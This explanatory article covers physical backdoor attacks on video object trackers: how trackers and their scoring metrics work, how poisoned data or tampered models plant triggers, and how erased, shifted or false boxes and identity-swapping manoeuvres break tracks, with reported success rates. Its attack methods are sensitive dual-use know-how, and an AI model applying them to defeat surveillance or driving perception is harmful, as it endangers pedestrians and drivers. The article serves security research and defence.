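# Physical backdoor attacks on video object tracking and defences against them

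## What do a video tracker and a backdoor do?

A video object tracker is a computer vision program that locates an object, such as a car, a pedestrian or a ball, in each frame of a video. It usually marks the object's position with a rectangle called a bounding box. Surveillance systems, self-driving cars, drones and sports analysts rely on trackers. Modern trackers are neural networks, or chains of several, trained on large collections of annotated images and video.

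A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in such a network, either during training or by altering the finished model. The network works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, comes into view, and then it fails in the way the attacker intended. Some triggers are pixels edited into the video. A physical trigger is a real object in the filmed scene, such as a sticker or a printed shirt, so the attacker can use it without access to the camera or the computer that processes the video.

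### Following one object

The only information a single-object tracker gets about its target is a box around it in the first frame, drawn by a person or supplied by another program. The tracker must then find the same target in every later frame. Chen (2026) explains in *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* that the target may belong to any category, including one absent from the training data, and that frames arrive as a stream, so the tracker cannot use later frames to resolve uncertainty about the current one. Because knowing what a category such as cars looks like is not enough, trackers usually compare the current frame with the first one.

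Most designs make the comparison between two image crops. The template is a crop around the target as first shown, and in most trackers it stays the same for the whole video. The search region is a larger crop from the current frame, centred on the place where the tracker last put the target. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *BadTrack*, give the sizes for SiamRPN++, a much-studied tracker. For a target of width $w$ and height $h$, the template is a square with side

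$$a_z = \sqrt{\left(w + \tfrac{w+h}{2}\right)\left(h + \tfrac{w+h}{2}\right)}$$

and the search region has twice that side. A target 100 pixels wide and 50 high gets a template about 148 pixels across, of which it fills less than a quarter. The rest is background. Anything outside the search region plays no part in that frame's result.

SiamRPN++ is a Siamese tracker, meaning it uses two identical branches to extract features separately from the template and the search region. A correlation step compares the two sets of features and produces a score map, a grid in which each entry rates one candidate box. One output branch classifies candidates as target or background, and a second refines the position and size of the box. To train the classification branch, a candidate is labelled positive if it overlaps the annotated box by more than a set amount, and negative otherwise. If the template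 and search region come from different videos, all candidates are negative. Anything near the target but outside its box in the training footage therefore serves as an example of background.

One-stream Transformer trackers do away with the separate branches. They cut both crops into patches, turn each patch into a vector (a token), and send all the tokens together through one stack of Transformer blocks. With $X$ for the search tokens and $Z$ for the template tokens, the features after $L$ blocks are

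$$F = T_L\big(\cdots T_2(T_1([X; Z]))\cdots\big).$$

Inside each block, attention lets every search patch exchange information with every template patch, so the tracker extracts and compares features in a single operation. A prediction head reads the final search features and outputs the box. *LoopTrack* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant framework among Transformer trackers, with stacks of 18, 24 or even 40 blocks. The paper's own variant passes the features repeatedly through three shared blocks and needs only 6.4 million parameters. Another family of trackers, which includes DiMP, takes several frames as input and doesn't divide the input into a small template and a larger search region.

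### Following many objects

A multi-object tracker has to find all objects of given classes, typically pedestrians or vehicles, without anyone first drawing boxes around them. It also has to give each object an identity number, which should stay the same for as long as the object is in the video. The sequence of boxes with the same number is called a track. If an object's number changes or passes to another object, the tracker has made an identity switch.

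The established design is tracking by detection. A detector draws boxes around objects in each frame, and a second step, association, matches these boxes to existing tracks. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) starts from a version of SORT, a deliberately simple tracker from 2016 that many later systems extend.

First the detector proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. Several boxes often cover the same object, so a filter called non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily. Boxes below a confidence threshold then drop out. The choice of threshold matters a good deal. In *Beyond the Survey*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that most detectors were most accurate on MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, at thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.6, and the popular detector YOLOX at 0.7.

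Next comes a forecast. For every existing track, a Kalman filter holds an estimate of the object's state, for instance the centre, width and height of its box together with the speed at which each is changing, and an estimate of how uncertain those values are. It moves the box forward on the assumption of constant velocity. If the camera itself moves, some trackers estimate that motion from the background and shift the forecasts to match. Once association has supplied a new box $z$ for the track, the filter corrects its forecast $x'$:

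$$x = x' + K(z - Hx'), \qquad K = P'H^{\top}(HP'H^{\top} + R)^{-1}.$$

Here $H$ extracts the box coordinates from the state, $P'$ is the uncertainty of the forecast, and $R$ is the assumed noise of the detector. The gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves toward the new box. It is larger when the forecast is more uncertain and smaller when the detector is assumed to be noisier.

To match forecasts with detections, the tracker needs a measure of how well two boxes agree. The standard one is intersection over union, the area that boxes $A$ and $B$ share divided by the area that they cover together:

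$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If a box slides sideways by half its width, its overlap score with its old position is only one third. Yang and colleagues tried several refinements of the formula but kept the plain version, which gave the most balanced results on their three benchmarks.

Position alone can mislead when people cross, so many trackers also use appearance. A separate re-identification network turns the image inside each box into a vector, and is trained to give similar vectors to images of the same person. Each track keeps a running average of these vectors, weighted nine parts old to one part new in Yang and colleagues' set-up, and the tracker adds the difference in appearance to the difference in position with fixed weights. Appearance alone is a poor guide. On DanceTrack, a benchmark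 of dancers who look alike, their tracker scored 31.6 with appearance alone, 60.2 with position alone and 62.9 with both on HOTA, an overall tracking score out of 100 defined below.

The costs form a table with a row for each track and a column for each detection. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost, and the tracker uses a threshold to discard pairs that are too far apart to be plausible. ByteTrack, a widely used successor of SORT, does this in two rounds, first with high-confidence detections and then with low-confidence ones, so it can still match a half-hidden person to a track in the second round.

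When a confident detection matches no existing track, the tracker starts a tentative one and confirms it only after it has lasted a minimum number of frames. If a track has no matching detection, the tracker marks it as lost. The Kalman filter keeps predicting the lost track's position for a set number of frames in case the object returns, and then the tracker deletes the track. An object that returns after that gets a new number.

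Tracking results depend most on the quality of the first step, detection. In Ma and colleagues' tests on MOT17, better detectors raised HOTA by 41.3 percent on average, compared with 4.2 percent for an added round of association. Most of the physical evidence on backdoors comes from experiments on detectors alone. These experiments are therefore relevant to trackers too, although a missed box is not the same as a broken track.

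Other designs merge some of these steps. Joint detection-and-embedding trackers such as FairMOT use a single network to produce both the boxes and the appearance vectors, but keep association as a separate step. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how query-propagation trackers combine more of the steps. The tracker carries over a set of track queries from the previous frame, up to a fixed maximum number. Each track query is a vector that holds the motion and appearance history of one object. The tracker then adds a set of detection queries for objects that have just entered. A Transformer decoder processes both sets together with the features of the current image, and produces a box and a score for each query. An updating module then turns the queries of active tracks into the track queries for the next frame. Because each track query keeps its object's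 identity from frame to frame, the tracker needs neither a Kalman filter nor a separate matching step.

No single tracker design performs best on every benchmark in 2026. Ma and colleagues still call tracking by detection the dominant approach, because developers can replace the detector without retraining the rest. In their own runs on DanceTrack, trackers that learn detection and association together scored 62.7 to 65.4 HOTA, compared with 46.5 to 61.7 for tracking by detection, but ran at roughly half the speed. In November, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TAQ-MOTR*, reported 72.0 on the DanceTrack test set with a query-propagation tracker, the best result in their main comparison. The older MOTRv2 had reached 73.4 with extra training data, post-processing and several passes per video. On SportsMOT, a benchmark of team sports, the new tracker scored 72.3, below the 74.2 scored by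 FDTA, which Liu and colleagues group with tracking by detection. Their tables also leave out SAM2MOT, a tracker built on the segmentation model SAM 2. A backdoor study therefore has to consider at least two quite different kinds of multi-object tracker.

### How researchers score trackers

Researchers mostly use two measures to evaluate single-object trackers. The first is based on the overlap between the predicted and true boxes in each frame. Researchers plot the share of frames whose overlap exceeds a threshold, for thresholds from 0 to 1, and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The second, precision, is the share of frames in which the predicted centre is within a fixed distance of the true centre, usually 20 pixels. (In work on detectors, precision means the share of reported boxes that are correct.) A box of the wrong size lowers AUC but doesn't affect precision if its centre is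 right.

Multi-object trackers need measures that also cover identity. MOTA, or multi-object tracking accuracy, counts errors frame by frame:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed boxes} + \text{false boxes} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{true boxes}}.$$

IDF1 first pairs whole predicted tracks one to one with whole true tracks so that as many boxes as possible agree. It then divides the number of agreeing boxes by the average of the numbers of predicted and true boxes. HOTA, higher-order tracking accuracy, is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score, $\sqrt{\text{DetA} \times \text{AssA}}$, averaged over a range of overlap thresholds. The detection score is the share of correct boxes among all true and predicted ones. The association score measures, for each correct box, how far its predicted track coincides with the true track. TAQ-MOTR's detection score of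 82.4 and association score of 63.1 have a geometric mean of 72.1, almost exactly the HOTA that Liu and colleagues report.

The measures can give very different scores for the same failure. Suppose one pedestrian is in view for 100 frames, and every box the tracker reports is exact.

| Failure | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every box found, but the identity number changes once, halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
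| Identity kept, but the box is missing in every second frame | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An attack that swaps identities would barely show in MOTA. An attack on a single object can go unnoticed in any of these measures because they pool everything in the video. For example, a backdoor that erases one of twenty equally long tracks lowers MOTA by only five points. Backdoor studies therefore also report an attack success rate, the share of triggered cases in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. For a tracker, this rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as a case. If a trigger hides a person in 60 of 100 frames, the rate is 60 percent when counted by frames, but it may be 0 or 100 percent when counted by tracks, depending on whether the track survived the gaps.

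### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

The formal description begins with the training set, $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and its annotation $y_i$. For a tracker the inputs are frames or pairs of crops, and the annotations are boxes. In the notation of Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, the attacker picks a subset $I_p$ and replaces each of its pairs:

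$$(x_i, y_i) \;\rightarrow\; (T(x_i; \tau),\, y_i'), \qquad \rho = \frac{|I_p|}{N}.$$

The trigger function $T$ puts the trigger into the image, and $\tau$ denotes its settings, such as pattern and position. The poisoning rate $\rho$ is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. In the simplest case, $T$ pastes a small square over some of the pixels. Training then runs as usual, and because the poisoned samples pair the trigger with a certain output, the network learns this connection along with its normal task.

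Poisoning is called dirty-label if $y_i'$ differs from $y_i$, and clean-label if they are the same. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker falsifies the annotation, for example by deleting the box around a person who wears the trigger. Anyone who compares the image with its annotation can notice the change. Clean-label poisoning leaves the annotations correct and relies on where the trigger appears. Single-object trackers are vulnerable to it because they take their negative examples from the target's surroundings. Huang and colleagues put their trigger in those surroundings, and the trained tracker then treated a target that carried the trigger as part of the background.

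A successful backdoor has to meet two conditions at once. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, state them for a backdoored tracker $f$, a video $V$ with true boxes $B$, the same video $G(V)$ with the trigger added, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that grows with tracking error:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(V), B)\big] \le \beta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(G(V)), B)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(V), B)\big] + \alpha.$$

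The first condition keeps the error on ordinary video below a small bound $\beta$, so that a buyer who tests the tracker finds nothing wrong. The second requires the error to rise by at least $\alpha$ when the trigger appears, which covers attacks that only aim to make the tracker fail. Other attackers want a particular failure, such as a box that shrinks or that follows the trigger instead of the target.

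The definition compares the backdoored tracker only with itself. This limitation matters most for physical triggers, because a large enough sticker will disturb even an unpoisoned tracker by covering the object. Separating the two effects requires a clean-model control, which tests an unpoisoned model on the same triggered video. Huang and colleagues ran this control with OSTrack, a one-stream single-object tracker, on the LaSOT benchmark. In one configuration, the trigger lowered the clean model's AUC by about one point and the backdoored model's by 48, so nearly all of the damage came from the poisoning. Without such a control, a study's success rate combines the effects of the backdoor and occlusion.

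With a physical trigger, the attacker can still paste the pattern into training images by computer, but cannot apply $T$ as a formula during the attack. How large, bright, tilted or blurred the pattern appears then depends on the scene and the camera.

### How a backdoor differs from an adversarial patch

A printed pattern can also defeat a tracker that nobody has tampered with. To make such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, the attacker holds the trained model's parameters $\theta$ fixed and searches for the pattern $t$ that causes the largest error. In a backdoor attack, the attacker usually picks $t$ first, and training then adjusts $\theta$ until the model reacts to $t$.

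According to Li and colleagues, an adversarial attack computes a new perturbation for each input, while a backdoor trigger works on any input without further computation. This distinction holds for many digital attacks, but it does not separate backdoors from adversarial patches, since an attacker can optimise a patch once, print it and reuse it. The reliable difference is the source of the weakness. A patch exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, and it may still work after the owner retrains the model on clean data. A backdoor trigger depends on tampering and should have little effect on an untampered model, which is what the clean-model control tests.

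The order of events also gives the backdoor attacker more freedom over how the trigger looks. The attacker can choose a plain shape or an object already common in the scene that won't attract attention, whereas a patch must have whatever texture the optimisation produces. Abbasi and colleagues also describe mixed attacks, which work only when a poisoned model is given a specially computed perturbation.

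### How the attacker gets in

Poisoning public data is the route that requires the least from the attacker, because few developers film and annotate their own training material. Huang and colleagues trained SiamRPN++ on four public collections of images and video. Yang and colleagues trained the detector in their multi-object tracker on two public collections of crowd images, plus each benchmark's own footage. Researchers download such collections from official websites, from third parties, or from public mirrors when the official site is slow or inaccessible. Anyone who runs a mirror can change both the images and the annotations. An attacker who can only add images to a collection that others will annotate is limited to clean-label poisoning. Both are poison-only attacks, in which the victim chooses the architecture, loss function and training schedule, and may filter the data before training.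 The attacker has to guess these choices and hope that altering a small share of the samples is enough.

Outsourced training gives an attacker much more control. A company that lacks the hardware or expertise to train its own tracker pays a third party to do it. Li and colleagues assume the attacker is this third party, with full control of the data and the training algorithm. The attacker can add a second objective to the loss function that rewards the network for reacting to the trigger, and can keep adjusting until the tracker performs well on clean video. The poisoned samples can look suspicious, because the customer never sees them. The customer sees only the finished model and its scores, so the attacker's main constraint is to deliver good scores.

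The third route is a tampered pretrained model. The attacker publishes a model, or replaces one in a repository, and waits for people to download it. The attacker may have full control over training, as in the outsourced case, or may edit the weights directly without using poisoned data. Whether the backdoor survives depends on how the victim uses the model. A victim who uses a complete tracker unchanged gets the backdoor intact. One who takes only the backbone, the part that extracts features, will train it further on other data for another task, and the backdoor has to survive that training. Abbasi and colleagues cite experiments in which classifiers built from backdoored image encoders inherited the backdoors.

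Current trackers are usually exposed to this route because they build on pretrained models. TAQ-MOTR starts from the published weights of a detector, LoopTrack takes its blocks from a pretrained vision model, and in Yang and colleagues' tracker both the detector and the re-identification network start from pretrained weights. A tracking-by-detection system can thus inherit a backdoor through its detector or its re-identification network. A compromised detector can remove a person from the output, while a compromised re-identification network leaves every box in place and can only change which track each box joins.

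## When does a detection error break a track?

Detectors miss people who are half hidden and report people who aren't there, so developers of multi-object trackers design the association step to tolerate both kinds of error for a while. An attacker who makes the detector fail in some frames may therefore leave every track intact.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes this tolerance with two numbers. The tracker creates a track only after it has detected an object in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after $R$ frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, the paper cites recommended values of $H = 6$ and $R = 60$. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps a lost track for only 30 frames, treats a detection as confident if its score exceeds 0.6, and rejects a match if the overlap between the detected box and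 the predicted one is below 0.2.

The attacks in this section used edited pixels, printed patches or a particular way of walking to fool untampered models, not backdoored ones. The results are still relevant to backdoors because the association step receives only boxes, scores and sometimes appearance vectors, so a given sequence of wrong boxes has the same effect on it whether a patch or a backdoor caused them. The results don't show how reliably a backdoor would produce that sequence.

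### A missing box

Suppose ByteTrack is following a pedestrian and a trigger interferes with the detector. If the trigger only lowers the box's score, say from 0.9 to 0.4, the track can continue because ByteTrack can still match the box to it in the second round. If the box disappears, the track becomes lost and ByteTrack omits the pedestrian from its output. The pedestrian regains the old identity number if the detector finds them again within 30 frames and the new box overlaps the forecast by at least 0.2.

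Other systems keep reporting the forecast while the detector misses the object. In the driving pipeline that Jia and colleagues attacked, a car stays in the tracking output for up to $R$ frames after the detector loses it. The same trigger would cause an immediate gap in ByteTrack's output but not in this pipeline's.

A gap can break a track before the buffer runs out if the forecast drifts away from the object. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, an error of one pixel per frame in the estimated sideways speed adds up to 27 pixels after 27 missed frames. The returning box then overlaps the forecast by just under 0.2, and ByteTrack gives the pedestrian a new number. Jia and colleagues saw this effect in tests on driving video, where an attack that only erased boxes succeeded in up to about 25 percent of cases even when it lasted fewer than $R$ frames. They attribute these successes to changes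 in the vehicle's heading during the gap. Very short gaps rarely do harm. *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) erased boxes for three frames on MOT17, and only 3.45 percent of ByteTrack's identities switched.

To be sure of ending a track, the attacker has to keep the object undetected until the buffer expires. If the detector misses the object in each frame with independent probability $p$, the chance that it misses every frame in a given run of 30 is $p^{30}$. The table also gives the corresponding probability for a 60-frame buffer, and the chance that a run of 30 misses occurs somewhere in 300 frames, or ten seconds of video.

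| Miss rate per frame, $p$ | A given run of 30 | A given run of 60 | Any run of 30 within 300 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.55 | over 0.99 |
| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.30 | over 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.05 | over 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.07 |

Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98 percent, because one detection in 60 frames, a miss rate of 98.3 percent, is enough to keep the track. Even at that rate, if misses were independent, the detector would miss every frame in a given run of 60 only 36 percent of the time. The attacker's odds are better in the last column. Someone who stays in view for ten seconds and goes undetected in 90 percent of frames will probably lose their identity number, but the detector will still find them in one frame out of ten.

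In real footage, conditions persist from frame to frame. A person who is far away, turned sideways or in shadow in one frame is usually so in the next, so a trigger tends to work or fail for many frames together. For a given average miss rate, this makes long gaps more likely. Suppose the average of 0.90 comes from equal amounts of footage in which the trigger always works and footage in which it works 80 percent of the time. Among 30-frame runs that stay within one kind of footage or the other, half are then missed in every frame, compared with 4 percent if frames were independent.

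Detectors show this bunching even without an attack. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) reports how long the detector YOLOv3 kept missing the same object during ten minutes of simulated driving. An attack that hid a pedestrian for 14 frames or a vehicle for 48 stayed within the 99th percentile of these natural runs of misses. If misses were independent and happened in one frame out of ten, 99 percent of runs would last at most two frames.

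### An object that never gets a track

If the object carries the trigger from its first appearance, the attacker only has to keep the detector from finding it often enough to start a track. Suppose the detector has an 80 percent chance of missing the object in each of 300 frames, again independently. A tracker that requires six consecutive detections then has about a 1.5 percent chance of ever starting a track. If it already had a track, with a 60-frame buffer, the chance of losing it would be below one in ten thousand.

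This advantage depends on a strict rule for creating tracks. ByteTrack's rule is lenient. Zhou and colleagues report that a new track has a probation of only one frame. If two successive detections are enough to create a track, an object that the detector misses 90 percent of the time still has a 94 percent chance of getting one within 300 frames. Bunched detections also work against the attacker, because they are more likely to satisfy the rule than the same number scattered through the video.

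It also matters where in the video the misses fall. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed adversarial stop signs, filmed them at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors found them. They fed these rates into a simulated car with a multi-object tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71 percent per frame, yet the car never ran the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The tracker always had a track of the sign before the car reached its braking distance. Under another attack, the detector still found the sign in 90 percent of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the braking distance of about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour.

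The 71 percent figure is misleading, since most of the apparent success was due to distance. Averaging the published detection rates for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a miss rate of 66 percent, mainly because that detector could not find any stop sign beyond 20 metres. A backdoor study that counts missed frames without a clean-model control can make the same error.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed attacks on four commercial car models and found that the cars typically keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, however long that takes. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to show the car a false sign, because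 a single detection is enough.

### A resized box

If a box shrinks about its centre to a fraction $s$ of its width and height, the smaller box lies wholly inside the original. Their shared area is $s^2$ times the original area, and the area they cover together is the original area, so

$$\text{IoU} = s^2.$$

At ByteTrack's published overlap threshold of 0.2, the tracker accepts the smaller box as long as $s$ is at least 0.45. A box at half its proper width and height still has an overlap of 0.25, so it stays in the same track. An enlarged box has an overlap of $1/s^2$, so it can grow to more than twice the proper width and height before the tracker rejects it.

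These limits apply to a sudden change. If a detector shrinks the box's width and height by 5 percent in each frame, the overlap from one frame to the next is about 0.90. As long as the Kalman filter's predictions follow the shrinking box, the tracker keeps matching it to the same track. After 30 frames the track is still unbroken, but the box has 21 percent of its original width and an overlap of less than 0.05 with the object's true outline.

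If a sudden change pushes $s$ below 0.45, ByteTrack rejects the match. The small box starts a new track and the original track becomes lost. If the trigger disappears within 30 frames, the full-sized box will match the lost track's forecast and the object will get its old number back, provided the forecast has not drifted. After 30 frames, the tracker has deleted the original track, and the full-sized box is too large to match the small one's track, so the object receives a third number.

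The threshold varies between versions. Zhou and colleagues list 0.1 for the official ByteTrack code and 0.3 for their version of SORT, so the smallest accepted $s$ is 0.32 and 0.55 respectively. Their own attack, described below, depends on the tracker accepting false boxes. With boxes at 0.4 of the original size, which gives an overlap of 0.16, it switched 88 percent of identities on ByteTrack but only 24 percent on SORT. A backdoor that resizes boxes may therefore break a track on one tracker but not on another.

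### A shifted box

When a box of unchanged size moves sideways by a fraction $d$ of its width, its overlap with the old position is $(1-d)/(1+d)$. ByteTrack's threshold of 0.2 therefore allows a jump of up to two thirds of the width. The tracker uses the misplaced box as the object's new position, and the Kalman filter shifts its estimate of the object's velocity in that direction.

Jia and colleagues built an attack on this inference called tracker hijacking. For a few frames, a digital patch on the back of a car makes YOLOv3 drop the true box and report one of similar shape beside it, as far away as possible while still matching the existing track. The filter then estimates a false velocity. When the attack stops, the detector finds the car in its true place, but the old track has moved too far to overlap it. With the recommended settings, the old track can continue for 60 frames without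 a matching detection, while the real car is missing from the output for the six frames it takes to start a new track.

On 20 clips of driving video, the attack needed two to three frames on average, and it succeeded close to 100 percent of the time when it fooled the detector for three frames. This figure depends on the detector producing the box the attacker wants. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, found that getting the detector to do this was the hard part, and that the older method worked only about a quarter as often as their own. Their printed patch hijacked the track in 77.5 percent of cases on average when tested on a real vehicle with a detector and a multi-object tracker, compared with 98.1 percent on recorded datasets.

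A backdoored detector could in principle learn to output the shifted box during training, so the attacker would not need to search for a suitable patch. But a constant shift would not reproduce the whole attack. If the trigger stays in view and always moves the box by the same amount, the filter receives one jump followed by normal motion, and its velocity estimate settles again. The track continues in the wrong place, and the box can rejoin it when the trigger disappears. The trigger does the most damage if it disappears within a few frames of the jump, while the false velocity is still large.

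### False boxes

A false box on empty ground starts a false track if it lasts long enough, but it doesn't affect other tracks. False boxes around a real object are more harmful. Zhou and colleagues' F&F attack erases the object's box and puts four slightly smaller ones around its position. The existing track continues with one of them, and the other three start new tracks. When the true box returns, the tracker assigns it to the track whose forecast fits it best, which is often one of the new ones.

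Zhou and colleagues attacked three multi-object trackers by editing pixels, with full knowledge of the detector but none of the association step. On MOT17, their attack switched 85 percent of ByteTrack's identities after three attacked frames. Their version of Jia and colleagues' hijacking attack switched 68 percent, and the erasure attack switched 3.45 percent. They counted the switched identities after the attack had ended, so these rates measure lasting damage to tracks.

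Both attacks lasted three frames, so the contrast between 85 and 3.45 percent shows that what the detector reports in place of the true box can matter more than how long the true box is missing. A backdoor that only deletes boxes needs a trigger that works almost continuously, while one that replaces them with several plausible boxes might need its trigger to work only briefly. The replacement backdoor would also be easier to notice, and Zhou and colleagues suggest monitoring for abrupt changes in the number of detections. They also expect the attack to be weaker against some trackers that use appearance, because each track's stored appearance changes slowly and helps the tracker match the true box to its old track.

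### Correct boxes, wrong identities

Tracks can also fail when every box is in the right place. *BankTweak* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the stored appearance vectors of trackers such as DeepSORT, a successor of SORT that matches mainly by appearance. The attack edits five frames to swap two people's identities. In the first three, it gives each person false appearance vectors, but the tracker still identifies both people correctly and so stores the false vectors in the right tracks. In the last two, it presents vectors that make the swapped pairing the best overall match. Each track then contains a genuine vector of the other person, so the swap persists without further edits.

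Shin and colleagues also tested a simple countermeasure to attacks that move boxes. Appearance-based trackers reject matches that are too far from an object's forecast position, and widening this limit lets an object rejoin its old track after a false jump. With the widest limit, the F&F attack lowered DeepSORT's IDF1 on MOT17 from 79.8 to 72.0, and BankTweak lowered it to 58.0. On StrongSORT, a later tracker, F&F lowered IDF1 by about 1 point and BankTweak by nearly 14.

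The experiment shows that identity errors caused through the re-identification network can last, but not that a printed trigger could cause them. The attack requires knowledge of both networks and control over the video feed. It also supplies different false vectors in successive frames, whereas a fixed pattern on a shirt would tend to produce the same vector each time.

An attacker can even leave the networks and the video alone. In *AdvTraj*, the attack of Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, a person passes on their identity number by the way they walk. One manoeuvre is to hurry up behind another pedestrian and brake abruptly. The filter expects the attacker to keep going, so the attacker's forecast lands on the target. If $a$ and $b$ are the two detected boxes, $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ the forecasts of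 their tracks, and $d$ the matching cost, the tracker swaps the numbers when

$$d(a,\hat b) + d(b,\hat a) < d(a,\hat a) + d(b,\hat b).$$

In simulation, with the attacker's path computed frame by frame, the method succeeded in every trial against SORT and in up to 93 percent of trials against five other multi-object trackers. People performing simplified manoeuvres in front of a real camera succeeded much less often. Against ByteTrack, in a surveillance setting with similarly dressed walkers, they succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, compared with a 12 percent rate of wrong identities when walkers crossed paths normally. Against StrongSORT, real-world attempts succeeded only in one driving scenario with similarly dressed walkers, at a rate of 15 percent.

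Those 12 percent matter for backdoor experiments because if people wearing a trigger cross paths in the test video, some identity switches will occur that the trigger did not cause. The clean-model control therefore has to use the same movements and the same printed pattern.

### Trackers that carry their own memory

An error spreads differently in query-propagation trackers, which have neither a Kalman filter nor a separate association step. Bouzidi and colleagues designed two attacks on these trackers, together called FADE. The first fills the limited set of track queries with false but persistent objects, leaving too few queries for real ones. The second makes each query unlike its previous state, so the tracker can no longer link an object across frames.

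On MOT20, a benchmark of dense crowds, the flooding attack halved MOTRv2's HOTA from 59.6 to 29.6. The older attacks Hijacking and F&F barely affected it, with scores of 58.3 and 58.9, although both lowered the earlier tracker MOTR's score by about 12 points on MOT17. Daedalus, an existing attack that simply fills the image with false detections, was about as effective as the flooding attack, reducing MOTRv2's HOTA to 29.3. FADE had a clear advantage on MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory. Its memory attack reduced MeMOTR's HOTA on MOT20 to 37.7, compared with 62.5 under Daedalus.

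In one example, a single attacked frame made MeMOTR drop all its tracks, and no new ones appeared until 15 frames later. The calculation with $p^{30}$ does not apply here, because the tracker itself can carry the effects of an attack into later frames. A brief appearance of a backdoor trigger might therefore have a long effect. However, the evidence for a physical trigger is indirect. The digital attacks alter pixels across the whole image, and the physical versions simulate electromagnetic interference with the camera's sensor and sound waves that shake the camera, whereas a printed pattern covers only a small part of the scene.

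## How have backdoors been planted in single-object trackers?

A single-object tracker searches each new frame only around the box it produced in the previous one, so one large error can leave the target outside the search region. It also has no association step to compensate for a bad box. Since 2022, researchers have planted several backdoors that exploit this weakness. The earliest required the attacker to run the training, while some later ones need only poisoned data.

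### When the attacker runs the training

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the tracker for a customer. They first tried the obvious method from image classification, falsifying labels. In one in ten training samples, the attacker stamps a small black-and-white square on the template or the search region and swaps the target and background labels of the candidate boxes. The tracker should then mistake the target for background whenever the square appears.

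The method worked on an old tracker and failed on a newer one. The table gives AUC on OTB100, a benchmark of 100 videos. Li and colleagues developed FSBA (few-shot backdoor attack) after label flipping gave disappointing results.

| Tracker | Training | No trigger | Trigger in first frame only | Trigger in first 10% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | Unpoisoned | 58.93 | 54.06 | 54.44 |
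| | Flipped labels | 53.78 | 9.51 | 7.64 |
| | FSBA | 57.82 | 10.20 | 6.49 |
| SiamRPN++ | Unpoisoned | 63.18 | 61.64 | 62.15 |
| | Flipped labels | 54.85 | 21.02 | 15.84 |
| | FSBA | 55.72 | 12.75 | 6.79 |
| SiamFC++ | Unpoisoned | 64.13 | 59.79 | 61.51 |
| | Flipped labels | 60.81 | 57.79 | 57.04 |
| | FSBA | 62.73 | 18.78 | 10.65 |

With the square trigger in the first frame, SiamFC++ trained on flipped labels lost 3.0 points. The unpoisoned SiamFC++ lost 4.3 points on the same videos, so there is no sign that the poisoning added to the harm the square did by covering part of the picture.

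Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of output branches. SiamFC has only a classification branch. SiamRPN++ adds a branch for the box's coordinates, and SiamFC++ adds a third that rates how central a candidate is. Flipped labels act only on the classification branch, and the network can fit them there without changing much else. At the end of training on SiamFC++, the trigger changed the classification loss by 0.43 but the coordinate loss by only 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 in an unpoisoned tracker. The shared backbone's features barely changed. On SiamFC, by contrast, the distance between triggered and clean features grew steadily during training. These measurements fit the explanation, but the three trackers also have different backbones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra branches.

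FSBA therefore targets the backbone, which feeds every branch. For a search region $x$, a template $z$, a backbone $b$ and a function $G$ that adds the trigger, the feature loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x, z) = \lVert b(x) - b(G(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert b(z) - b(G(z)) \rVert_1 .$$

Each term measures how far the trigger moves the features of one crop. The attacker alternates between maximising $\mathcal{L}_f$ on a tenth of the training data and minimising the ordinary tracking loss on clean samples. This training moves the triggered features so far from the clean ones that comparing template and search region no longer gives a sensible result. It does not specify where the tracker should put its box when the trigger appears.

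The backdoored SiamFC++ tracker scored 41 points below the unpoisoned one when only the first frame carried the trigger, and 51 points below when the first 10 percent of frames did. A single triggered frame also worked on the much longer test videos of LaSOT, which average about 2,500 frames. It cut the backdoored tracker's AUC from 49.25 to 16.39, while the unpoisoned tracker still scored 49.96.

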